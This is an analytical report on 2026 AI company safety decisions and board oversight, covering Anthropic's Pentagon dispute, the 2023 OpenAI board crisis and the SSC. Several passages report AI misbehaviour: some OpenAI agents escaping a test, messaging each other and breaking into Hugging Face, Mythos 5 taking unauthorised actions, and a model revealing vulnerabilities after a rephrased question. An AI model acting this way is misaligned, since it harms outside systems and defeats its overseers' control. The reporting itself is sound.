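Anthropic has also made one new promise that does not depend on what its rivals do. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and may lengthen the wait over time. Two weeks is short, and outsiders could check the wait only with access to Anthropic's internal systems. But the promise is specific enough that such a check could establish whether Anthropic had kept it.

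## Delays, refusals and restricted releases that cost money

Giving up revenue is stronger evidence of a commitment to safety than a promise is, but companies also turn down money for ordinary commercial reasons. To judge whether safety was the motive, it helps to ask whether the company expected the cost when it acted, whether the cost was larger than the likely gain in reputation, whether a purely commercial company would have done the same, and whether the company later reversed its decision. Anthropic's delay of the first release of Claude was an early case, and there were several more in 2026.

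### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use Claude for every lawful purpose. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws its account from a later court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still banned "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Dario Amodei three days to accept any lawful use, and Amodei refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

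Anthropic knew it was risking this. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) lists the Pentagon's threats to stop using Claude, apply a label it had never used against an American company, or use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to remove the safeguards. Amodei noted that the Pentagon was calling Claude both a security risk and essential to security, so Anthropic may have doubted that the Pentagon would carry out every threat.

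The most direct loss was small relative to Anthropic's revenue. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) reported that the contract at risk was worth $200 million. According to court filings summarized in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, Anthropic's head of public sector business expected the company to lose more than $150 million a year in existing and planned Pentagon work. Anthropic's revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so $150 million was less than 1% of its annualized revenue.

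The indirect loss could have been far larger, because the designation might deter military contractors and other businesses. Anthropic's finance chief told the court that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". One financial technology customer halved a $10 million contract, and the dispute disrupted talks with financial institutions worth about $180 million. But Anthropic was asking the court for help, which gave its executives a reason to stress the damage. A few days earlier, Amodei (2026) had told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation did not affect the vast majority of them.

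Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the following quarter. It might have grown even faster without the dispute, and a judge in San Francisco suspended some of the sanctions on 26 March, which limited the harm. Still, if the refusal cost Anthropic billions, the loss is hard to see in its accounts.

The refusal also brought good publicity. Booth reported that Claude overtook ChatGPT on 28 February to become the top free app in Apple's American store. Anthropic could have expected some of this, but it makes much of its money from businesses, and a company seeking publicity would be unlikely to choose a fight that might scare away those customers. At the time of the decision, the possible loss was probably larger than the likely gain in reputation.

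A purely commercial company would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms, perhaps after negotiating softer wording. The Pentagon had said it would contract only with companies that accepted any lawful use. OpenAI has a Pentagon contract, so it presumably agreed to some version of those terms. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to reveal whether the SSC reviewed the deal.

There were some commercial reasons to refuse. Amodei argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and a supplier whose software killed the wrong people could face lawsuits and a staff revolt. Amodei did not reject such weapons in principle and had offered to help make them more reliable. Legal caution is a weaker explanation for the ban on mass surveillance, because he objected to surveillance even where it was legal.

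The Pentagon's account makes the refusal look less necessary. It said it did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or remove humans from targeting decisions, and Fortune (2026) suggested that the two sides might define the terms differently. Anthropic replied that the proposed compromise included "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". Pentagon officials also worried that a supplier with strong views might make its software stop working during an operation. According to the court opinion, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which Anthropic suggested was a misunderstanding.

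Judges disagree about why the Pentagon acted against Anthropic. In August the San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, struck down one designation and wrote that national security was no excuse to "punish and retaliate against government critics", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. It held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because Anthropic campaigned for regulation. If Lin is right, refusing without arguing in public might have cost Anthropic less.

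The appeals court held that Anthropic's motives made no difference under the law, so its statement that it had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" is not a finding about them. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. If the ruling stands, a refusal by another supplier will be a stronger signal than Anthropic's was, because the supplier will know the consequences in advance, but fewer suppliers will be willing to refuse.

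The Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work away from Claude by mid-June, according to *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026). Anthropic had not backed down by autumn, and in October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) thought in November that the court would probably agree to do so.

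Anthropic's first refusal is better evidence of its intent than the months of persistence that followed, because once it had declared that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position, giving in would have been humiliating.

Amodei announced the decision in his own name and did not mention the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The dispute is therefore evidence about Anthropic's management, with no public sign that directors restrained anyone. It is also little evidence of how Anthropic would treat a dangerous model of its own. Two days before refusing the Pentagon, the company dropped its general pledge to pause development, which gave it more freedom over what to build even as it kept its limits on what customers could do with Claude.

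### Restricted access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its first Mythos model only to selected organisations, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic wanted them to repair their systems before attackers had similar tools, and offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. The lost sales are harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many customers would have paid for Mythos or how many bought another Claude model instead. Management presumably made the decision to restrict the release, as it does for most Anthropic releases.

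Sceptics saw the restriction as marketing, since calling a model too dangerous to sell also advertises how capable it is. OpenAI disparaged the limits on Mythos, then within weeks, by the end of April, restricted its own cybersecurity model, according to Clauday's *Sam Altman Eats His Words on Cyber Access*, a summary of a TechCrunch report. Clauday attributes the reversal to government pressure. Whatever the reason, it suggests that a purely commercial company might well have restricted a model like Mythos too.

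The restriction may also have cost Anthropic few sales, because it may not have had enough computing power to serve many more Mythos users. The company was still renting expensive capacity at short notice that summer, so it probably had little to spare in the spring. Lawyers might have recommended the restriction too, because the company could have faced lawsuits and new regulation if criminals had used Mythos to attack a hospital.

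Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, makes a different criticism in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He argues that the instinct to restrict access after Mythos came out left defenders with less time to find their own weaknesses. Brockman runs a competitor, but the objection is reasonable, because small companies and volunteer software projects also need defending and are the least likely to be selected for access. Anthropic's policy makes most sense if access widens faster than attackers catch up.

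Anthropic's next restriction was a response to a government order, not a voluntary sacrifice. In June the company took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline after the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them. Roytburg cites media reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had got Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and had taken this to the White House. Anthropic called the flaws minor, said that rival models could do the same, and sent senior staff to Washington to argue against the order. Anthropic wanted to keep selling the models, but someone who knew only that it had withdrawn them might have praised its caution.

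Anthropic also limited how much Fable 5 would help outsiders with AI research. Fortune (2026) quotes Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objecting that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for that purpose. Anthropic may have lost some customers as a result, but the limits also slowed its competitors, so they are very weak evidence of concern for safety.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

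OpenAI stopped some of its work in the summer of 2026 after its models broke into Hugging Face and a separate model, Astra, turned out to be better at hacking than any before it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error towards a reward) on the company's latest models intended for release. On 7 August the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It then paused all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

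The pause was short. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted its largest training run on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, but at first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave no figure. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports an estimate of $4 million to $15 million, but only for the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the breach. Based on the earlier calculation that a three-month delay cost OpenAI about $3.3 billion in revenue, delaying Astra by 27 days would cost about $1 billion. The true figure is probably much lower, because OpenAI had not finished testing Astra by 7 August and kept working on its other products. The new monitoring is a longer-lasting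 expense, because it adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

The pause was consistent with the promise about Critical models in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Keeping that promise would normally be good evidence of commitment, because outsiders had little power to punish OpenAI for breaking it. The pause is weaker evidence because the Hugging Face breach had already made continuing much less attractive. Almost any company whose models had just broken into another business would fix the security flaw before running more tests, if only to avoid lawsuits and a second scandal.

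OpenAI denied that its new safeguards were "a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but accepted that the breach had made them more urgent. Sam Altman said the company had always promised to act if capabilities outstripped safety. OpenAI also had other reasons to look careful, as it was preparing to sell shares and several senior safety staff had recently left. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, and that more researchers would have quit without a pause (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). The article also reports that Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, welcomed the pause as a possible guide for the future.

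The pause may have made Astra safer. In tests designed to elicit attacks on the systems around a model, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol attempted them 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and some of the alignment work behind Astra began long before August, so it is hard to tell how much the extra weeks contributed.

It is also unclear whether any director asked for the pause. OpenAI's statements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September do not mention the SSC, and the framework already required management to act.

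Anthropic paused some of its training that summer without announcing it at the time. On 14 August it said its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. About two weeks later it disclosed that it had stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks after incidents in July, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In one incident, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute.

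Anthropic is unlikely to have paused some of its AI training for publicity, since it didn't disclose the pause at first. But the pause was also a response to an incident, and Anthropic revealed it only after OpenAI had won praise for a similar step. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, as saying that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

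Both companies also reassigned engineers who could have been building things to sell. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April, and Brockman says that OpenAI reassigned 25% of its production engineers. However, both companies have good commercial reasons to invest in security, because their main asset is a file that thieves can copy.

### Refused customers and investors

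Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars by refusing to serve firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. It announced a ban on Chinese-controlled companies in September 2025, when its revenue was about $1.4 billion a quarter. If the lost sales were for one year, they amounted to at least 5% of Anthropic's revenue, a much larger share than the Pentagon contracts represented. Amodei published the company's estimate while trying to persuade the Pentagon of Anthropic's patriotism.

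The ban had some commercial benefits, because it made training rival models on Claude's answers harder for Chinese developers and pleased American officials who wanted to limit China's access to advanced AI. Those benefits were uncertain, though, and the lost sales were fairly easy to foresee. The ban is reasonable evidence that Anthropic's leaders will give up money for a cause they believe in, but the cause is mainly national security.

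The clearest reversal was by Anthropic, which refused Saudi investment in 2024 but began to seek money from Gulf states after Amodei decided to do so a year later. This suggests that a company may abandon principles it adopted when they required little sacrifice.

| Act | Was the cost foreseeable? | Was it larger than the gain in reputation? | Would a purely commercial company have done it? | Was it later reversed? |
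|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | Yes, though not its full size | Probably, judged at the time | Probably not | Not by November 2026 |
| Restricting the first Mythos model | Partly | Unclear | Quite possibly | No clear reversal |
| OpenAI's August pause | Yes, and OpenAI could end it at any time | Unclear | Probably, after the breach | Ended within weeks, with new safeguards |
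| Banning Chinese-controlled customers | Yes | Probably | Possibly | No known reversal |
| Refusing Saudi investors | Partly | Unclear | Possibly | Yes, in 2025 |

The Pentagon refusal is the strongest of these cases, mainly because the Pentagon stated the penalty in advance and at least one competitor seems to have chosen differently. OpenAI's pause would have been much more informative if the company had paused before an incident, or if Astra had stayed off the market long enough for a rival to take its customers.

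### Refusals that outsiders never hear about

Publicly known refusals are a poor sample of what companies turn down. A developer that refuses ten dangerous contracts and announces one looks no more principled than a developer that refuses only one and announces it. A third developer might refuse twenty and announce none, perhaps because its customers insist on confidentiality or because its managers see no reason to publicize its refusals, and it would look worse than the other two.

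Dangerous deals that companies accept are just as easy to miss. A developer can publicise the one customer it rejected and keep quiet about similar customers it served. To judge how selective it was, outsiders would need to know how many such offers it received and what each was worth. A company that never received a tempting offer, or lacked the computing power to accept one, may also have a spotless record without giving anything up.

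This makes it risky to rank developers by their known sacrifices. Anthropic appears in most of these cases, perhaps because it gives up more than its rivals, but it also publishes more about its reasons, and its brand benefits from the publicity. Google DeepMind and Microsoft may have cancelled unannounced products over safety concerns.

Board decisions are especially likely to stay hidden, because directors can ask for another month of testing before the company announces a release date. The public learned that the SSC had formally requested delays to two OpenAI models only because its chair had to testify in a lawsuit.

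## The dismissal and return of OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's board publicly dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out lost their seats. Most of the people involved later testified under oath in a lawsuit, so outsiders know far more about this decision than about most others by an AI company's board.

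### What the directors knew

At the time, OpenAI's nonprofit board directly controlled the for-profit company and chose its own members, so investors could not remove a director. According to Fried and Reiter, the directors apparently also had no legal duty to protect investors' money. OpenAI had advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

OpenAI's board had nine members at the start of 2023, but Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left that year and nobody replaced them. The remaining six were Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair; Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; and three independent directors. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner was a Georgetown researcher who had worked for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research.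 None of the independent directors owned shares in OpenAI, according to the statement OpenAI (2023) published on the day of the dismissal. Toner and McCauley can reasonably be called safety directors, as can Sutskever, who had recently begun to lead research on controlling superhuman AI.

The three departures made the dismissal possible. Sutskever said in a deposition in October 2025 that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it was not feasible while most of the board was friendly with Altman. The four directors who voted to dismiss Altman were a majority of the six-member board, but they would have been a minority before the departures, when the board had nine members.

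The directors' complaints were mostly about what Altman had or hadn't told them. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from social media, according to Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, gives three more examples. In winter 2022, Altman told the board that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later found that it had approved only one. He did not mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. The directors were also surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund.

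ChatGPT ran on a model that had been available to developers for months, and staff saw it as a minor research preview, so managers may honestly have thought the board did not need to hear about it. The GPT-4 examples are more worrying because the directors relied largely on what management told them to oversee safety. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

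In October 2023 Toner's CSET paper, which compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, caused a quarrel on the board. Toner says that Altman lied to other directors to try to push her out. Sutskever thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such a paper, and at one point he supported removing her. This makes it harder to explain his later vote to dismiss Altman as loyalty to a safety faction. According to Toner, the directors were already seriously discussing Altman's dismissal, but the quarrel gave them a reason to hurry. If an ally of Altman had replaced Toner, the board would probably have split three to three.

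Sutskever prepared a 52-page memo at the request of the three independent directors and sent it only to them. It accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's technology chief. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to end the discussions, and he used a disappearing email because he worried about leaks.

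### From the dismissal to the return

At noon on Friday 17 November, the board told Altman on a video call that it was removing him as chief executive and director. The directors left Brockman out of the call and removed him from the board too, but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned instead, and several senior researchers also left. The board's public statement named Murati as interim chief executive and said that Altman "was not consistently candid" with the directors, but gave no examples.

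Microsoft, which owned 49% of the for-profit company, learned of Altman's dismissal only moments before OpenAI announced it. Microsoft declared its support for the new leadership, then pressed privately for Altman's return. Other investors, led by Thrive Capital, also pressed for his return. Thrive had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the dismissal put that purchase in doubt.

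OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would collapse without Altman. Jason Kwon, the strategy chief, argued that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". Toner answered that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. She was arguably right, because the charter put humanity's interests ahead of the company's, but her answer would have reassured few employees.

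That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever confirmed these talks at the trial and said he was "not excited" about the idea. In his deposition he recalled that the other directors were much more supportive and that the talks ended very quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

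On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI team. By Monday, 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, reported that Sutskever now said he "deeply regrets" his part in the dismissal.

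The board gave in late on Tuesday and agreed to reinstate Altman. D'Angelo stayed on the board, while Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, replaced Toner, McCauley and Sutskever. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first, and the new board promised an independent review. Altman told staff, in a message that OpenAI published, that the company had not lost a single employee or customer.

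It is unclear how much of the revolt Altman organised. He has said he meant to accept the dismissal until other people fought it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, notes that a 2026 New Yorker investigation gives a different account. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Altman did return at least partly on his own terms. California Insider reports that Musk's lawyer questioned Altman at the trial about conditions for his return, which included replacing the old board and vetting a new one with the approval of Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive.

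### Whether the dispute was about safety

The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated Altman's dismissal for the new board, attributed it to a breakdown of trust. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, it found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development, although many people had assumed that the directors dismissed Altman to stop something dangerous.

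The review has obvious limits. OpenAI published only a summary, and the two directors who oversaw the review, Taylor and Summers, had joined the board in the deal that restored Altman. Finding that he should have stayed dismissed would have been very awkward for them. According to the summary, Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", which is a weak finding in his favor because boards may dismiss a chief executive for much less.

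But the review was more favourable to the old directors than its reputation suggests. WilmerHale found that they had acted within their authority and that their public statement accurately described their reasons. Taylor told reporters that the firm also found they had acted in good faith, according to an Associated Press report in Indiana's Daily Journal. The firm did criticise them for acting hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

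The former directors' accounts mostly agree with this. According to CBS News, Toner testified that a pattern of behaviour led to the dismissal rather than any single cause. McCauley described lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff. In *OpenAI #12*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the "safety coup" story was false and that Altman's allies spread it to discredit the directors.

Sutskever's testimony carries particular weight because it went against his financial interest. He still owned about $7 billion of OpenAI shares, and damaging Altman could have lowered their value. But he also runs a competing company, and he had checked very little of the memo. One passage concerned Altman's account of whether the model GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the review had taken place and had not spoken to Kwon, whose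 opinion Altman had supposedly misrepresented. He had relied on Murati, who has since testified that Altman "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

Altman told the court that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and regretted what he called misunderstandings. Taylor and Summers had written in 2024 that they found him "highly forthcoming" after six months of almost daily contact. Their account is relevant, but a chief executive who had just been dismissed over candour and reinstated had strong reason to be candid with the new board.

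The board's immediate reason for the dismissal was probably doubt about the chief executive's honesty, and safety was one reason why his honesty mattered so much. A board that cannot trust what it is told about safety reviews cannot tell whether a model is safe, even if it has no complaint about any particular product. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom Musk's lawyers paid at least $300,000, testified that a board could not accept a chief executive skipping a safety review and lying about it, even if the model turned out to be harmless. That principle is sound, although Schizer was assuming the lawyers' version of the facts.

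### What *Musk v. Altman* decided

Elon Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, sued in 2024, claiming that its leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. He sought $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft for the nonprofit, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The nine jurors reached their unanimous verdict in less than two hours (Michigan Public, 2026). The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*) and dismissed the case. Musk vowed to appeal (PBS).

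The verdict left OpenAI's leaders and structure in place. The jury did not decide whether the company had betrayed its mission, whether Altman had misled the directors, or whether they were right to dismiss him. The testimony is still valuable because witnesses risk prosecution if they lie under oath, but the jury did not have to say which witnesses it believed.

### Why the board lost

The directors had clear legal authority but lost the dispute within a week. At least five problems may explain why, and a better-designed board could have avoided some of them more easily than others.

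Critics of the staff prefer to explain the letter by money, because employees were about to sell shares at a high price and a collapse would have made those shares nearly worthless. But many employees also admired Altman, or thought that OpenAI's collapse would be bad for the world. Sutskever said he was not worried about his own shares and backed Altman's return because he did not want the company destroyed. The letter doesn't show how much each motive mattered. It is also uncertain how many of the 700 would have left, since signing a conditional threat carries little risk once most colleagues have signed. A board could wait until a share sale is over before it acts, but staff would still have a financial stake in the shares they had not sold. Any developer that pays its staff in shares has this problem, however good its directors are.

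Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to resign believable. Employees usually risk something by resigning, but Microsoft was ready to take all of them and publicly promised to match their pay. The offer also weakened the directors' best argument for refusing to give in. Letting OpenAI collapse might have served the mission if dangerous work had stopped, but the same people would have continued it at Microsoft, with no nonprofit overseeing them. When the directors approved Microsoft's investment, they could have asked it to promise not to recruit OpenAI's staff. Microsoft might well have refused, and such promises can break competition law. Even with a promise, other rivals would have been happy to hire the staff.

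The board communicated poorly, and better directors could have done much better. Staff and investors heard that Altman had not been candid, but not what he had said or hidden. Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" on this and called the dismissal "amateur city", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, a copy of a Wired report. The directors had some reason to keep their plan secret, because anyone they warned might have told Altman. But they could have prepared a fuller explanation and briefed Microsoft and senior staff as soon as the call ended. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, which suggests the directors did not know the company well enough to judge the risk.

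Finding a successor was even more clearly the board's job. The directors had expressed "the utmost confidence" in Murati, but within three days she was asking for Altman's return. Shear, who replaced her, had no time to win support. The board would have been in a much stronger position if it had quietly secured a willing successor first, though the search might have revealed its plans.

Finally, the directors had no evidence they could show people. Their case rested on a confidential memo full of second-hand claims. They could have suspended Altman, hired outside lawyers to interview witnesses and published a summary before making a final decision. That would have taken weeks, during which investors and employees could have organised against them, but it would also have given people who were undecided a reason to wait.

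Evidence might not have been enough to make the dismissal last. Much of it came out in 2025 and 2026, and Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) also described memos by Dario Amodei accusing Altman of deception. Altman kept his job, and investors kept putting money into OpenAI. But by then he had been back for more than two years, and people may have been more open to persuasion during the first weekend after the dismissal.

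Sutskever said the process was rushed "because the board was inexperienced". Inexperience probably does explain the problems with communication, succession and evidence. A more experienced board would still have had to contend with the staff's shares and Microsoft's offer, but it might have prevented the revolt. If Murati had appeared with the directors on Friday afternoon and explained what she had seen, far fewer people might have signed the letter. All five problems occurred within the same few days, so we cannot tell from this one case how much each mattered.

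### Whether the directors achieved the opposite of their aim

Fried and Reiter argue that the dismissal backfired. On their account, the directors removed Altman at least partly because they thought he was unsafe, but he returned, most of the directors left, and researchers who cared about safety later founded competitors. Fried says in Gioino's *Harvard Law* (2026) that the directors' attempt to increase safety seems to have harmed it overall. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the directors also endangered investors.

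The danger to investors was real but brief, since OpenAI was worth far more a year later than before the crisis. The harm to safety is harder to judge. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. The old directors' defeat led directly to that loss of experience, but its link to the researchers' departures is weaker. Sutskever said he left in 2024 because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company. Jan Leike, who led safety research with him, wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for "quite some time" (Fortune, 2024). Fried and Reiter also count Murati among the safety-minded researchers, although she ran OpenAI's products as well as its safety work.

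A fair test would compare the outcome with what would have happened if the directors had done nothing. Toner might have lost her seat anyway, and Altman might have filled the three vacancies with people he liked. The old board could have become just as compliant within a year, without a review or any public record of the directors' complaints.

Another reply is that the crisis led to better safeguards. After the review, OpenAI created a board committee on its mission, a whistleblower hotline and a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, and it later cited the last two in its defence. These changes followed from the crisis, but its link to the Safety and Security Committee is weaker. OpenAI announced that committee in May 2024, less than two weeks after Sutskever and Leike left, and the committee's present powers come from the 2025 restructuring. The crisis may have made the two attorneys general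 more alert, but they would have had a say in the restructuring anyway.

If the dispute was about honesty, the directors were trying to get a chief executive they could believe, not to make a particular model safer, and "the opposite of their aim" is too strong. They failed to get one, but that is different from making the problem worse. Fried and Reiter accept that the motive may not have been safety, and even suggest that the directors may simply have disliked Altman, but they argue that the damage was the same whatever the motive. That is a good answer about the danger to investors, but whether the directors defeated their own purpose depends on what that purpose was.

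Marcus argues in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that the directors showed good faith by giving up their seats rather than letting OpenAI dissolve. This reading is reasonable, and it is hard to reconcile with the picture of the directors as fanatics who would sacrifice the company for a theory. It also suggests that future opponents could defeat a board that is unwilling to let its company collapse by threatening to cause a collapse.

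Toner and McCauley drew a different lesson, writing in May 2024 that they stood by the dismissal and that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves without outside regulation, as Business Insider reported. This one defeat shows that a board's legal power over a chief executive can fail in practice, even when investors have no vote, but not that such boards usually fail. It is also poor evidence about ordinary safety decisions, because the directors never tried to block a release. Employees who would resign to save a popular leader might accept a month's delay to a model, especially if their own colleagues had found the fault behind it.

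## What safety directors have done since 2024

OpenAI's old board tried to restrain the company by dismissing its chief executive. Since 2024, safety directors have mostly had the smaller task of deciding whether a particular model is ready for release, and outsiders rarely see them do it. The best evidence that they have changed anything is the testimony that Zico Kolter, chair of OpenAI's SSC, gave in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026.

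### Zico Kolter's testimony

Not For Private Gain quotes a transcript in which Kolter said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, which also delayed the model. He added that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

Kolter was under oath, and OpenAI's staff and records could have contradicted a false account, so the two requests almost certainly happened. But he had reasons to describe the committee favourably and little reason to volunteer how short a delay was. He chairs the committee, and evidence that it worked helped OpenAI's case, because Musk was asking the court to undo the restructuring that gave the committee its present powers.

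Outsiders still don't know which models Kolter meant, when the delays happened, how long they lasted or whether OpenAI changed anything before release. The committee has existed since 2024, so its requests may predate the powers it gained in October 2025. In July 2025, for example, Sam Altman postponed the release of a publicly downloadable model so that staff could run more safety tests. That may have been one of the two delays, or the committee may not have been involved.

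The cost of delaying a release depends heavily on the length of the delay and on the model. At OpenAI's growth rate in the third quarter of 2026, holding back a leading model for a week might cost about $250 million, using the same assumptions as the earlier three-month estimate, while holding back a minor one might cost almost nothing.

The lack of pushback may mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, but they would also have had little reason to object if the delays were short or the staff were behind schedule anyway. Kolter's account would be stronger evidence of the committee's authority if he had described an argument that it won.

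The requests for data are in some ways more encouraging than the formal requests, because members who ask for missing data have presumably read what they already had. It would help to know how many models the committee reviewed. Two formal requests in five reviews would suggest a demanding committee, while two in fifty would suggest a fairly relaxed one, unless managers had learned to fix problems before the review. Even with these gaps, the testimony makes it hard to argue that the committee exists only for show.

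### The Hugging Face breach

Ten weeks after Kolter testified, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face. About 700 AI agents, copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own, took part. They copied several of Hugging Face's private code repositories, and agents also got into OpenAI's own research systems. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the dates below from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports.

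| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart begin to exchange messages. A team notices that month but does not understand the significance. |
| 27 June | Staff link suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test, but advise that stopping it "was not required". |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server. OpenAI repairs it, which also erases the agents' messages. |
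| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an attack. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible. |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, publish their own investigation. |

OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI's software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour did not cover these tests. One employee later admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

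Not For Private Gain argues that the breach was foreseeable and avoidable. Hindsight probably makes the early warnings look clearer than they were, since a company running huge numbers of tests must see a lot of odd behaviour. Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems during tests, so poor isolation was not unique to OpenAI. OpenAI's decision to restart its tests on 7 July is harder to excuse, because it came three days after agents had crashed a server and ten days after staff had connected suspicious activity to the testing.

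Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC had heard about any of this. The company's internal reporting may have failed to inform the committee, its members may have known and misjudged the danger when they let the tests continue, or they may have asked for precautions that management did not take. The most likely explanation is probably that the committee knew little before the attack, because the staff closest to the tests had not understood what was happening.

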